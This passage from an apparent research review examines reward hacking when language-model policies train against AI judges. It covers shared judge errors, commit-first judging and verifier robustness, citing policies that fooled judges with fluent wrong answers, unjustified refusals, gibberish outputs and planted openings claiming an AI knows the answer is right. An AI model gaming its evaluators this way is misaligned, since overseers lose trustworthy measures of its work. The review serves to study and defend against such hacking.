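A judge from another company might not have been much better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By one standard calculation, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

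No policy had trained to fool the judges in that test, but optimization can also find errors that judges share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), answers that fooled a policy's training judge also fooled a judge from another model family, although an answer key showed they were wrong.

### Why a rising gold curve is ambiguous

The scores from the two judges can be written as sums:

proxy score = quality + shared error + the proxy's own error

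gold score = quality + shared error + the gold judge's own error

Subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels out quality and the error they share, leaving only the difference between their separate errors. The gap between the scores therefore can't be used to measure quality or shared error. The table gives invented examples in which the gold judge has no error beyond what the judges share.

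| Case | Quality | Shared error | Proxy's own error | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Real improvement | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Ordinary overoptimization | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Overoptimization through shared error | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Comparing the proxy and gold scores detects ordinary overoptimization, because the gap between them grows from 0 to 7. But the comparison can't distinguish real improvement from overoptimization through errors the proxy and gold judge share, because both cases produce the same two scores, with a gap of 1. A gold curve that never turns down could therefore result from either.

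More judges don't solve the problem if they share the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this by substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose each response is better than we thought by some amount, which can differ between responses, and every judge's error on that response is lower by the same amount. The scores stay the same, so we can't determine from them alone which account is true. Researchers need evidence from outside the group of judges, such as an answer key, or a further assumption about the errors. Adding a single stronger judge isn't enough, because we can't distinguish its own random errors from an error that all the other judges share.

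Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the new test detects 80% of patients and the reference test detects 50%. The comparison gives the correct 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but 96% if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. A proxy judge that repeats the gold judge's mistakes gets an inflated agreement score in the same way.

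A falling gold curve is easier to interpret. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while proxy reward kept rising to 72%. They argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift the whole curve up or down but couldn't make it turn from rising to falling.

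They also acknowledge that this argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes. Something like that happened to Liu and colleagues' gold judge. The judge may have had the same weakness throughout, but the weakness could substantially raise average gold reward only once the policies exploited it regularly.

Shared error can also come from the instructions that judges follow. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the training judge and three frontier models as the reference, all with the same rubrics. On medical questions, training reward and reference reward rose closely together, as they would if the answers were really improving. But the three reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, and the starting policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

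Ratings on seven-point scales suggest why. The trained policy's responses had become more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded correctness or avoiding something undesirable. The judges that worked without rubrics were also language models and could be wrong too, but the small gap between training and reference reward didn't establish that quality had improved.

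### What the variants rule out

Liu and colleagues also trained policies against judges that lacked one or more features of the successful reasoning judges. The table compares four of the fine-tuned judges.

| Judge | What it learned from, besides gold scores | Agreement | Gold reward of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B reasoning | The gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 4B reasoning | Nothing | 85.10 | Ordinary reward hacking |
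| 8B reasoning | Nothing | 85.99 | Ordinary reward hacking |
| 14B non-reasoning | The gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | Ordinary reward hacking |

The 8B judge that never saw the gold judge's reasoning agreed with the gold judge about as well as the 4B judge that did, but the policies trained with them performed very differently. Both judges wrote out reasoning before scoring, so neither reasoning by itself nor agreement on a fixed test set can explain the rising gold curves.

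For the rubric variant, the gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14B judge used it both in training and when scoring the policies' responses. The rubrics raised its agreement from 87.82 to 89.72, slightly above the 89.34 of the 8B judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning, but policies still hacked it. Having the gold judge's criteria evidently didn't protect the 14B judge as well as learning how to apply them protected the 8B judge. However, the 14B judge also didn't reason, and no variant combined rubrics with reasoning.

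Finally, Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning it. The judge soon gave the policies higher scores, but reasoning alone was again not enough, and their gold reward improved very little.

The successful judges all reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge how to reason. They may have succeeded because they had become better at recognizing quality, or because they had become more like the gold judge, including its weaknesses.

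### A better proxy or a copy of the gold judge's blind spots?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the gold judge's reasoning provided more detailed supervision than its scores did. The learning judge can't tell from a score of 3 what was wrong with a response, but a written evaluation might identify a false claim and explain why it matters. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) offers some support. Its judges showed less bias when they imitated a teacher's reasoning before reinforcement learning than when they first learned only to give verdicts.

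This explanation accounts for the absence of ordinary reward hacking, because a judge that had learned to check claims would be harder to fool with a polished but poor answer. But it doesn't explain why the same judges rewarded pointless refusals, which a good proxy for quality should have given low scores.

The other explanation is that the judges learned the gold judge's systematic errors along with its skills. If the gold judge often accepts claims in a response without checking them, a judge that imitates its reasoning may learn to do the same. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges trained on a teacher model's verdicts and written feedback ranked the teacher's own responses too highly, and that both the verdicts and the feedback contributed to this bias.

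Copying would explain how the policies learned to fool a gold judge they had never trained against. It would also explain why policies trained against judges that hadn't seen the gold judge's reasoning could fool only those judges, since each judge's mistakes would have been largely its own. However, copying doesn't easily explain the GPT-4.1 result, because none of the judges had imitated that model's reasoning.

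Both explanations could be partly right. In the 2025 study of teacher bias, a judge trained on GPT-4's feedback was more accurate than one trained on GPT-3.5's, but it still favoured GPT-4's responses. Under either explanation, the imitating judges predict the gold judge's scores better when a policy starts writing unusual responses. It is still disputed how much of that improvement brings their scores closer to true quality.

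A third possibility is that many language models are vulnerable to text that describes itself as good, whether or not they have imitated one another. The judges that learned from the gold judge's reasoning may have had fewer easily exploited flaws, so the policies kept exploring until they found this common one. That would explain both the GPT-4.1 results and the 700 to 1,000 steps before the surge, but the study didn't test it.

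Three experiments could help separate these explanations:

- **Show the late responses to other judges.** If the reasoning judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning reject these responses, copying becomes more likely. If they accept them, the weakness is probably common. This test needs no new training.
- **Change the teacher.** Researchers could train two judges on the same gold scores but with reasoning from different models, then train policies against each judge. If copying is the main cause, each policy should fool its own judge's teacher more than it fools the other teacher.
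- **Have people score saved checkpoints.** If the imitating judges produce a higher peak in human ratings, they were better proxies for quality, whatever the policies learned later. The ratings would also show when quality peaked.

### Which results still hold?

The finding that gold reward collapses under non-reasoning judges still holds. Liu and colleagues found a weakness that makes the gold judge overrate bad responses, which can raise gold reward but can't explain a fall.

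The comparison between the 1.7B judges is also fairly reliable. Gold reward eventually fell under both the reasoning and the non-reasoning judge, so neither set of policies had found a lasting way to exploit the gold judge's errors. The higher peak under the reasoning judge therefore probably reflects better responses. But the 1.7B reasoning judge also imitated the gold judge's reasoning, so a small amount of error shared with the gold judge could have raised the peak.

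The slow rise under the 4B and 8B reasoning judges before the surge is probably real improvement too, but a few overrated responses could still inflate the average. If one response in 20 received four undeserved points, average gold reward would rise by 0.2.

The comparison of low, medium and high effort holds only in part. Shared error can't easily explain why hacking was more severe under the low-effort judge, but the late surge could explain some of high effort's advantage over medium effort.

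Gold-judge scores did not fall under the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, but that is not good evidence that overoptimization had disappeared. For the Llama policy trained against the 4B judge, the responses show that quality had collapsed by step 1,100. True quality may have peaked shortly before the surge, but finding that peak would require scoring the earlier checkpoints with human raters or another independent standard.

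## Does the way a judge thinks matter more than how long it thinks?

Two judges can reason at equal length, but one may look for reasons to accept or reject an answer while the other solves the problem itself and then compares results. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou found that a judge of the first kind accepted about 72% of a policy's wrong answers and a judge of the second kind about 1%. The test used only grade-school mathematics, and the second judge may also have thought for longer.

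### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Each model acted as both policy and judge. It wrote four answers to each problem, judged them without an answer key, and then learned by DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou checked every final answer against the key, so accuracy serves as the gold reward.

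Zhou made the policy answer in a rigid format with its reasoning mode switched off to keep accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The table shows the 4B model's results on 1,319 new problems. The first two rows average three runs, and the last row comes from one of those runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
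| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

Gold reward never rose here, much as in Wang's experiments with mathematics judges, so it has no peak. The policy made about as many mistakes as before, but the judge accepted more of them. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before training, so padding doesn't explain the change. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely moved, so the problem came from the judge's reward rather than the training algorithm.

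Adding more judges of the same kind helped only a little. A panel of three models from different families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer. When Zhou trained a policy against such a panel, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

### Why a judge scores plausibility

Suppose a policy must work out how many stickers Maya has left after she buys three packs of eight and gives away a quarter of them. It answers, "3 × 8 = 24, and a quarter of 24 is 6, so she has 6 left." Both calculations are right, but 6 is the number she gave away. A judge that follows the steps may miss this, but one that solves the problem itself gets 18 and detects the mismatch.

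Without an answer key, a judge can only know that an answer is correct by working it out. Recognizing that an answer looks correct takes much less effort, and the two methods usually agree until a policy trains against the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found that weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Reasoning that looked good misled strong judges too.

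The damage has a ceiling. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

gap = acceptance rate − a = (1 − a)f − am

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, which is 0.79 at an accuracy of 0.21. The gap was already 0.51 before training and rose to 0.74.

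The bound follows from arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. The experiment shows that training pushed the gap most of the way to the bound. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% before training and the gap afterwards was only 0.09. Even then, the judge accepted 54% of the answers that were still wrong.

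### Committing to an answer first

Zhou then had the same 4B model judge the trained policy's answers in other ways.

| How the judge reached its verdict | Wrong answers accepted | Problems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the answer it was shown | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Had instructions to recompute the solution, with the answer in view | 71.9% | 128 |
| Wrote down its own answer first, with the policy's answer in view | 1.2% | 128 |
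| Solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The recomputing judge accepted about 64 of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the smaller sample, and the judge that committed first accepted about one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge that committed first accepted 3.5%. Hiding the policy's answer made little further difference.

A short argument explains the low rates. Suppose the judge fixes its own answer without using the policy's, and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

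share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

where the judge's accuracy refers to the problems that the policy got wrong. The 4B judge solved 93% of problems, which gives a ceiling of about 7%. The observed rate is lower still because a judge and a policy that both go wrong often reach different numbers.

The recomputing judge's 71.9% is far above that ceiling, so the policy's answer must have influenced its verdicts. Zhou also derives a minimum for that influence. If the excess over the ceiling is Δ, the judge's own answer must carry at least 2Δ² nats of information about the answer it was shown, which is 0.84 nats for Δ = 0.649. This figure assumes that the judge followed its instructions to solve the problem and then compare answers, which it may not have done.

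Training a policy against an ordinary judge can push the judge towards accepting every wrong answer. A delay in overoptimization would only postpone this, whereas this bound limits how many wrong answers the judge accepts however long training continues, provided the judge commits to its own answer independently and stays accurate. The limit can still shift as the policy improves, because the problems the policy still gets wrong will tend to be hard ones, which the judge is also more likely to get wrong.

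Zhou credits the judge's independence for the improvement. But the comparison also changed the rule for accepting an answer, from a score to a match, and probably the amount of thinking. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens. The same 4B model was right 21% of the time as a policy with reasoning switched off and 93% when it solved problems as a judge, which suggests it had much more room to reason as a judge. Zhou never varied the thinking budget while keeping the procedure fixed. A recomputing judge with a few thousand tokens might have done much better than 71.9%.

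### Using the independent judge as a reward

A judge can catch bad answers after training more easily than it can withstand a policy trained against it. Zhou therefore repeated the self-training with a new reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which is consistent with a true false-acceptance rate of up to 1%.

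The independent judge prevented reward hacking, but accuracy stayed flat in these runs too, so the experiment can't show whether committing first raises peak accuracy. Even the answer key had added only three points in this setup.

A second set of runs used Google's Gemma-3-12B as the policy. When trained on its own ordinary verdicts, it learned to exploit them in three of five runs, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 54% to 75–82%. When the judge was Qwen3-4B, solving the problems independently, none of three runs showed hacking. Three clean runs alone would be modest evidence, since two of the five ordinary runs were also clean.

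A comparison on identical text is more convincing. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two of the hacked Gemma runs when it scored them in the ordinary way, but accepted only 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems first. Here too, though, its reasoning mode was on when it solved the problems, with up to 2,048 tokens.

### Selecting programs with best-of-n

Zhou also tested committing first without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, this time with its reasoning mode on. Judges chose among the programs, and hidden unit tests checked whether the chosen ones worked.

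With the 1.7B model as its own judge, the gap between acceptance and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.588 at n = 16. By the usual best-of-n formula, 16 draws correspond to only 1.8 nats of KL divergence. The pass rate of the selected programs rose only from 27% to 29%, so selection raised acceptance but barely improved quality.

| Judge | Gap at n = 16, ordinary | Gap at n = 16, committing first |
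|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reported | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 0.225 |

Committing first made the 1.7B judge worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge (95% interval for the reduction: 0.064 to 0.237), but much less than in arithmetic. When the 8B judge committed first, its gap was zero at n = 1 but rose to 0.227 when it chose among 16 programs. So even if a judge is unbiased on average, selecting the program it scores highest can favor programs it overrates.

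The proof doesn't cover programming tasks, where the judge can't require an exact match because two correct programs can look completely different. In the main test, the judge committed to a sketch of an algorithm before assessing the program, so it could still accept a program that only looked correct. Requiring the judge to write a complete program first gave nearly the same result (0.231 for the 8B judge). Thinking length also varied, since a judge could use up to 24,576 tokens to solve a problem but only 12,288 to judge a program.

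The wording of the instructions mattered even more for some judges. On the same programs, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of −0.106 with a strict prompt, meaning that it rejected too much, and 0.722 with a lenient one.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge that commits first protects against hacking only if it commits to something correct. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested what happens when it commits to something wrong. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, had Claude Sonnet 5 write small Python functions in 12 rounds of eight candidates. The two best candidates from each round seeded the next. Half of a candidate's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The table counts candidates that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests, in two runs per condition.

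| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that committed first |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parse written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the winning program joined intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge's reasoning was specific and relevant but supported the wrong verdict. It found the faulty line, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks.

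On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted inputs that it should have rejected. In one run, the search learned to reproduce this mistake, and the candidates settled at 0.667 on the hidden tests, exactly the score of the judge's solution. The evaluator gave them 0.99. The other run recovered to 0.958.

Luck may have helped on the first task. In separate trials, Opus 4.8 solved it in only one of three attempts, so it could easily have committed to a wrong solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three attempts, and when used as an ordinary judge it accepted only 4 bad candidates out of 96. Two further tasks were too easy to be informative. These samples are tiny, but they suggest a simple check before using such a judge, which is to measure how often it can solve a sample of the tasks itself.

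If more thinking helps a judge solve more problems correctly, it lowers the maximum number of wrong answers the judge can accept when it commits to its own answer before seeing the one it is grading. A judge that sees the answer first could use the same tokens to build a better case for that answer. The advice to commit first hasn't reached standard tools. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations for tasks where committing first makes sense and found none that did it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view.

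### What could a judge commit to before reading an essay?

A judge can check part of an essay as it would a sum, by working out the answer before reading the response. In the earlier example about boiling water on a mountain, it could first write that lower air pressure is the cause, and the response's claim about cold air would not match. It could also decide in advance whether a request is permissible. That might have exposed the pointless refusals that fooled the gold judge of Liu and colleagues, though they didn't test such a judge.

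Having a judge write its own answer first isn't enough if it doesn't have to use that answer when judging. GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer first on Arena-Hard's hard prompts and still favoured the pairwise-trained policy.

A judge might commit to criteria for qualities such as structure or insight. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses. In many pairs, the worse response was longer or better formatted. Judges either had no criteria, wrote their own, or received criteria written by people. Both kinds of criteria were written from the request alone.

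| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Committing to their own criteria helped these judges by 3 to 7 points, and using human criteria added another 22 to 28. In one example, a user asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human criteria required the response to say that this was unrealistic. The model's criteria required particular software libraries instead, so the judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to handle every case.

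More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with 4 sampled sets of criteria to 46.8% with 32, and repeated refinement didn't help either. Apparently, a judge that starts with the wrong criteria doesn't find the right ones by thinking longer. However, the study measured accuracy on fixed pairs and didn't optimize a policy against these judges.

A reference solution can strongly affect a judge's marks. In a Durham University experiment, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to physics questions. Giving the models a correct solution reduced the average error of their combined mark from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks, but a deliberately false one raised it to 31.6%. A judge that writes its own reference could be misled in the same way if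 that reference is wrong.

A marking scheme didn't help the models rank physics essays. But the human markers' own rankings barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.05, so researchers have no reliable way to tell whether a judge's commitment was right or wrong on a task like this.

Having a judge commit to notes about the responses, rather than to criteria, can make its verdicts worse. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), judges wrote down evidence about two responses and then chose between them using only those notes. Compared with judges that wrote evidence and a verdict in one go, their agreement with human preferences was 4.3 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6 points lower for GPT-5. Sonnet also used more than twice as many tokens (4,183 against 1,864). A judge that commits to criteria should therefore still see the essay when it decides.

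### Breadth against depth

Few studies change how a judge reasons while keeping the length roughly constant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close in *Beyond Length Scaling*, where they trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason in one of two ways. A "breadth" judge compared responses on many criteria, while a "depth" judge first solved the task and then used its solution to assess fewer points. The breadth judge averaged 824 tokens per verdict and the depth judge 702. The table gives their accuracy on pairs where one response is objectively correct and on pairs where the choice depends on preference.

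| Training | Style of reasoning | Correctness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Unstructured | 72.2% | 68.2% |
| Imitation only | Breadth | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Imitation only | Depth | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Unstructured | 76.4% | 68.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Breadth | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Depth | 77.7% | 71.0% |

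After imitation, each style did better on one kind of task. After reinforcement learning, the depth judge had caught up on preferences and led by 6.2 points on correctness, with slightly shorter reasoning. A judge that learned to choose between the styles did best on both (78.7% and 72.6%). How these judges reasoned clearly affected their accuracy, but the study has no overoptimization curves.

### Step-by-step verifiers in training

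A judge can structure its thinking by solving the problem first or by checking the solution line by line. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of verifier for mathematics from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first gave only a final verdict. The second marked each step as correct or incorrect before the verdict, and the third also wrote a reason for each mark. The researchers then used the verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

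When policies could lay out their solutions freely, they exploited all three verifiers, and the more elaborate verifiers failed sooner. Policies reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps against the two step-by-step verifiers, while the verdict-only verifier lasted until about step 400. Accuracy on test problems then fell to nearly zero. An automatic check on the format of solutions stopped this exploit without any extra thinking by the verifier. Policies also exploited some rewards that gave credit for individual steps, through the way they divided up their work.

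With the format check in place, the verifier that wrote reasons produced the best policy, which averaged 41.1% accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The policy trained with the verifier that only marked steps averaged 34.0%, and the one trained with the verifier that gave only a verdict averaged 33.5%. Training on the true answers gave 38%. Yet the verifier that wrote reasons had scored lower than the one that only marked steps (65.7 against 67.5) on a fixed test of finding the first mistake in a solution. It also wrote more text per verdict, so its advantage in training could have come from the extra length as well as the reasons.

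## What can be inferred from judge accuracy and from best-of-n selection?

Thinking usually makes judges more accurate. Some ways of making a judge more accurate delay overoptimization but others don't, and the evidence conflicts on whether thinking is one that does. Accuracy gains alone therefore don't show that thinking delays overoptimization, and few experiments test this directly by varying a judge's thinking while a policy trains against it.

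### Does thinking make judges more accurate?

The cleanest test keeps a judge's weights fixed and switches its reasoning on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with three Qwen3 judges on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. The table gives each judge's accuracy without and then with reasoning.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
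|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0% | 44.5 → 46.6% | 47.8 → 48.1% | 51.5 → 70.3% |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0% | 46.6 → 60.1% | 71.6 → 71.7% | 65.8 → 86.9% |
| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1% | 60.1 → 78.8% | 84.2 → 87.7% | 77.1 → 96.1% |

Reasoning raised the 4B judge's accuracy by an average of 10.5 points across the four categories and used 1.8 times the compute. Combining several verdicts without reasoning used three times the compute and raised accuracy by less than one point.

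Thinking barely changed the two smaller judges' accuracy on safety, where the right verdict depends on rules about what to refuse. A written rubric raised the 4B judge's safety accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% with thinking. This gap may matter for overoptimization, because the responses that fooled the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' study were unjustified refusals.

Jayarao and colleagues also had another model pad the worse response. The 4B judge kept its verdict in 73.9% of cases without reasoning and 83.5% with it. This result is more relevant to overoptimization than accuracy is, because policies often exploit a preference for length. However, the model that added the padding was not trained against this judge.

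Further thinking brings smaller gains. *ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, and a judge must find the first wrong step in each. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* (2025) compared several ways for DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models to do this. The scores are F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, with a maximum of 100.

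| How the judge reasoned | 7B judge | 32B judge | 32B judge, grade-school problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain for the whole solution | 54.5 | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| Eight chains and a majority vote | 60.9 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| One chain for each step | 64.8 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Several chains for each step | 73.7 | 82.8 | 86.6 |

A solution has 7.6 steps on average, so the second and third methods use about eight times as much compute as the first. With this extra compute, the 32B judge gained two or three points overall but lost two to four points on the easiest problems.

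Checking every step also selected no better than a single chain of thought about the whole solution when the judges had to pick the best of several solutions, and it used more compute. This was partly because it rejected many solutions with correct answers. The researchers read 90 such rejections by the 7B judge and found a real error in 44% of the steps it had flagged, so the extra thinking had often found a flaw that did not change the final answer.

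### Does a more accurate judge hold up for longer?

Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training, then recorded how far each policy fooled its judge. His judges answered "yes" or "no" in a single token, without reasoning. He expressed their accuracy as AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The table shows the seven judges he paired with his smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Onset is the step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3, and the plateau is its average late in training.

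| Judge | AUC before training | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |

Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to fool the more accurate judges less. The interval is probably too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies. Without the strongest judge's two pairings, the correlation weakens to −0.45, which could easily arise by chance with only ten pairings.

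The evidence on timing is weaker. The correlation between judges' AUC and the onset of overoptimization was 0.51, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.92. Overoptimization may start later with more accurate judges, but these data are also compatible with no relationship.

Within each family, policies fooled the larger judge less. Across families, neither size nor AUC reliably predicted how much a judge would be fooled. The 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge had almost the same AUC, but their plateaus were 0.82 and 0.67. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, plateaus ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 across the three families. Even the strongest judge went from accepting 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers to 47%.

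The answers that fooled it were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. One correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge that redid the sum would catch this, so reasoning could plausibly have helped, but Wang didn't test whether it would.

His runs also can't show a delayed peak, since accuracy barely rose in any of them. For the larger policy, the reward was the cause, since training that policy on the true answers with the same settings raised accuracy by 5.4 points.

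In Wang's comparison of two pairings, the judge's own skill seemed to matter more than its lead over the policy. A 3B judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B policy than a 7B judge had over a 1.5B policy, yet the fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps with the 3B judge and 45 with the 7B one. However, 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

### When accuracy rises and robustness falls

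In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with reference answers. Simple rules accepted the answers that clearly matched the reference, and a language model rechecked the rest. Gupta and Joshi's comparison between verifiers that write text and verifiers that only classify comes from these experiments.

The table compares three of these second-opinion models. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the model accepted. The fourth column shows how often a planted opening, such as a claim that an AI assistant knows the answer is right, led the model to accept a wrong answer.

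| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Fooled by planted openings | During policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | No hacking |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | Hacking after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B, no reasoning | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | No hacking |

Fine-tuning made the reasoning model more accurate but easier to exploit. The policy learned to answer with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, and true reward dropped steeply towards the end of training. At their best checkpoints, policies trained with the fine-tuned model averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the original model and 55.0% with the rules alone.

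An ordinary test set doesn't contain answers like "{", so it can't reveal this weakness. The original model had similar flaws, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find them.

The most accurate verifier wasn't the most robust either. Another reasoning model, general-verifier, matched xVerify-3B on precision and beat it on recall (0.86 against 0.78), but planted openings fooled it 22.1% of the time. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' judges had nearly equal agreement but produced very different policies.

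### Which accuracy tests predict overoptimization?

Accuracy is more informative when the test is harder to pass for the wrong reasons. Kim and colleagues built 16 versions of a maths test for reward models and checked how well each version predicted overoptimization, which they measured as the area between the proxy and gold curves in best-of-n selection. The table shows r², the share of the variation in overoptimization among reward models that a test explains, for each of the two policies they used.

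| What the reward model had to rank | Mistral-based policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| A human's correct solution above a wrong one by an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A correct solution above three restyled copies of one wrong solution | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| A correct solution above one wrong solution from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| A correct solution above nine wrong ones from various models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
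| Three correct solutions above three wrong ones, all from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row concerns the design of the maths problems in RewardBench, the benchmark that Jayarao and colleagues used. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's versions of them averaged 407. The unaligned GPT-4 was also wordy, so a reward model could score highly by preferring terse answers. These problems are in RewardBench's reasoning category, where thinking gave the 4B judge its largest gain, 19 points. The gain may be real, but the part from these problems provides very little evidence about overoptimization.

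The last two rows give the indirect argument more support. A judge that ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, across solutions from many different models, probably has fewer exploitable preferences. If thinking raised accuracy on a test like this, that would be evidence of a smaller gap between proxy and gold reward.

But none of the 14 reward models reasoned before scoring, and the gap can be wide while gold reward is still rising. The tests that best predicted the gap were also not the best at predicting reinforcement learning results. One had an r² of nearly 0.9 for the gap but only 0.74 for reinforcement learning results, for which another test had an r² of more than 0.83.

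### Taking the thinking away

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came close to switching off a judge's thinking during policy training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with a language model as the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on problems like those in a mathematics competition, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. An answer key supplied the gold reward.

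With the standard judge, the policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. A policy trained on the answer key reached 77.3%. When the researchers weakened the judge by disabling its chain of thought and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to exploit it faster.

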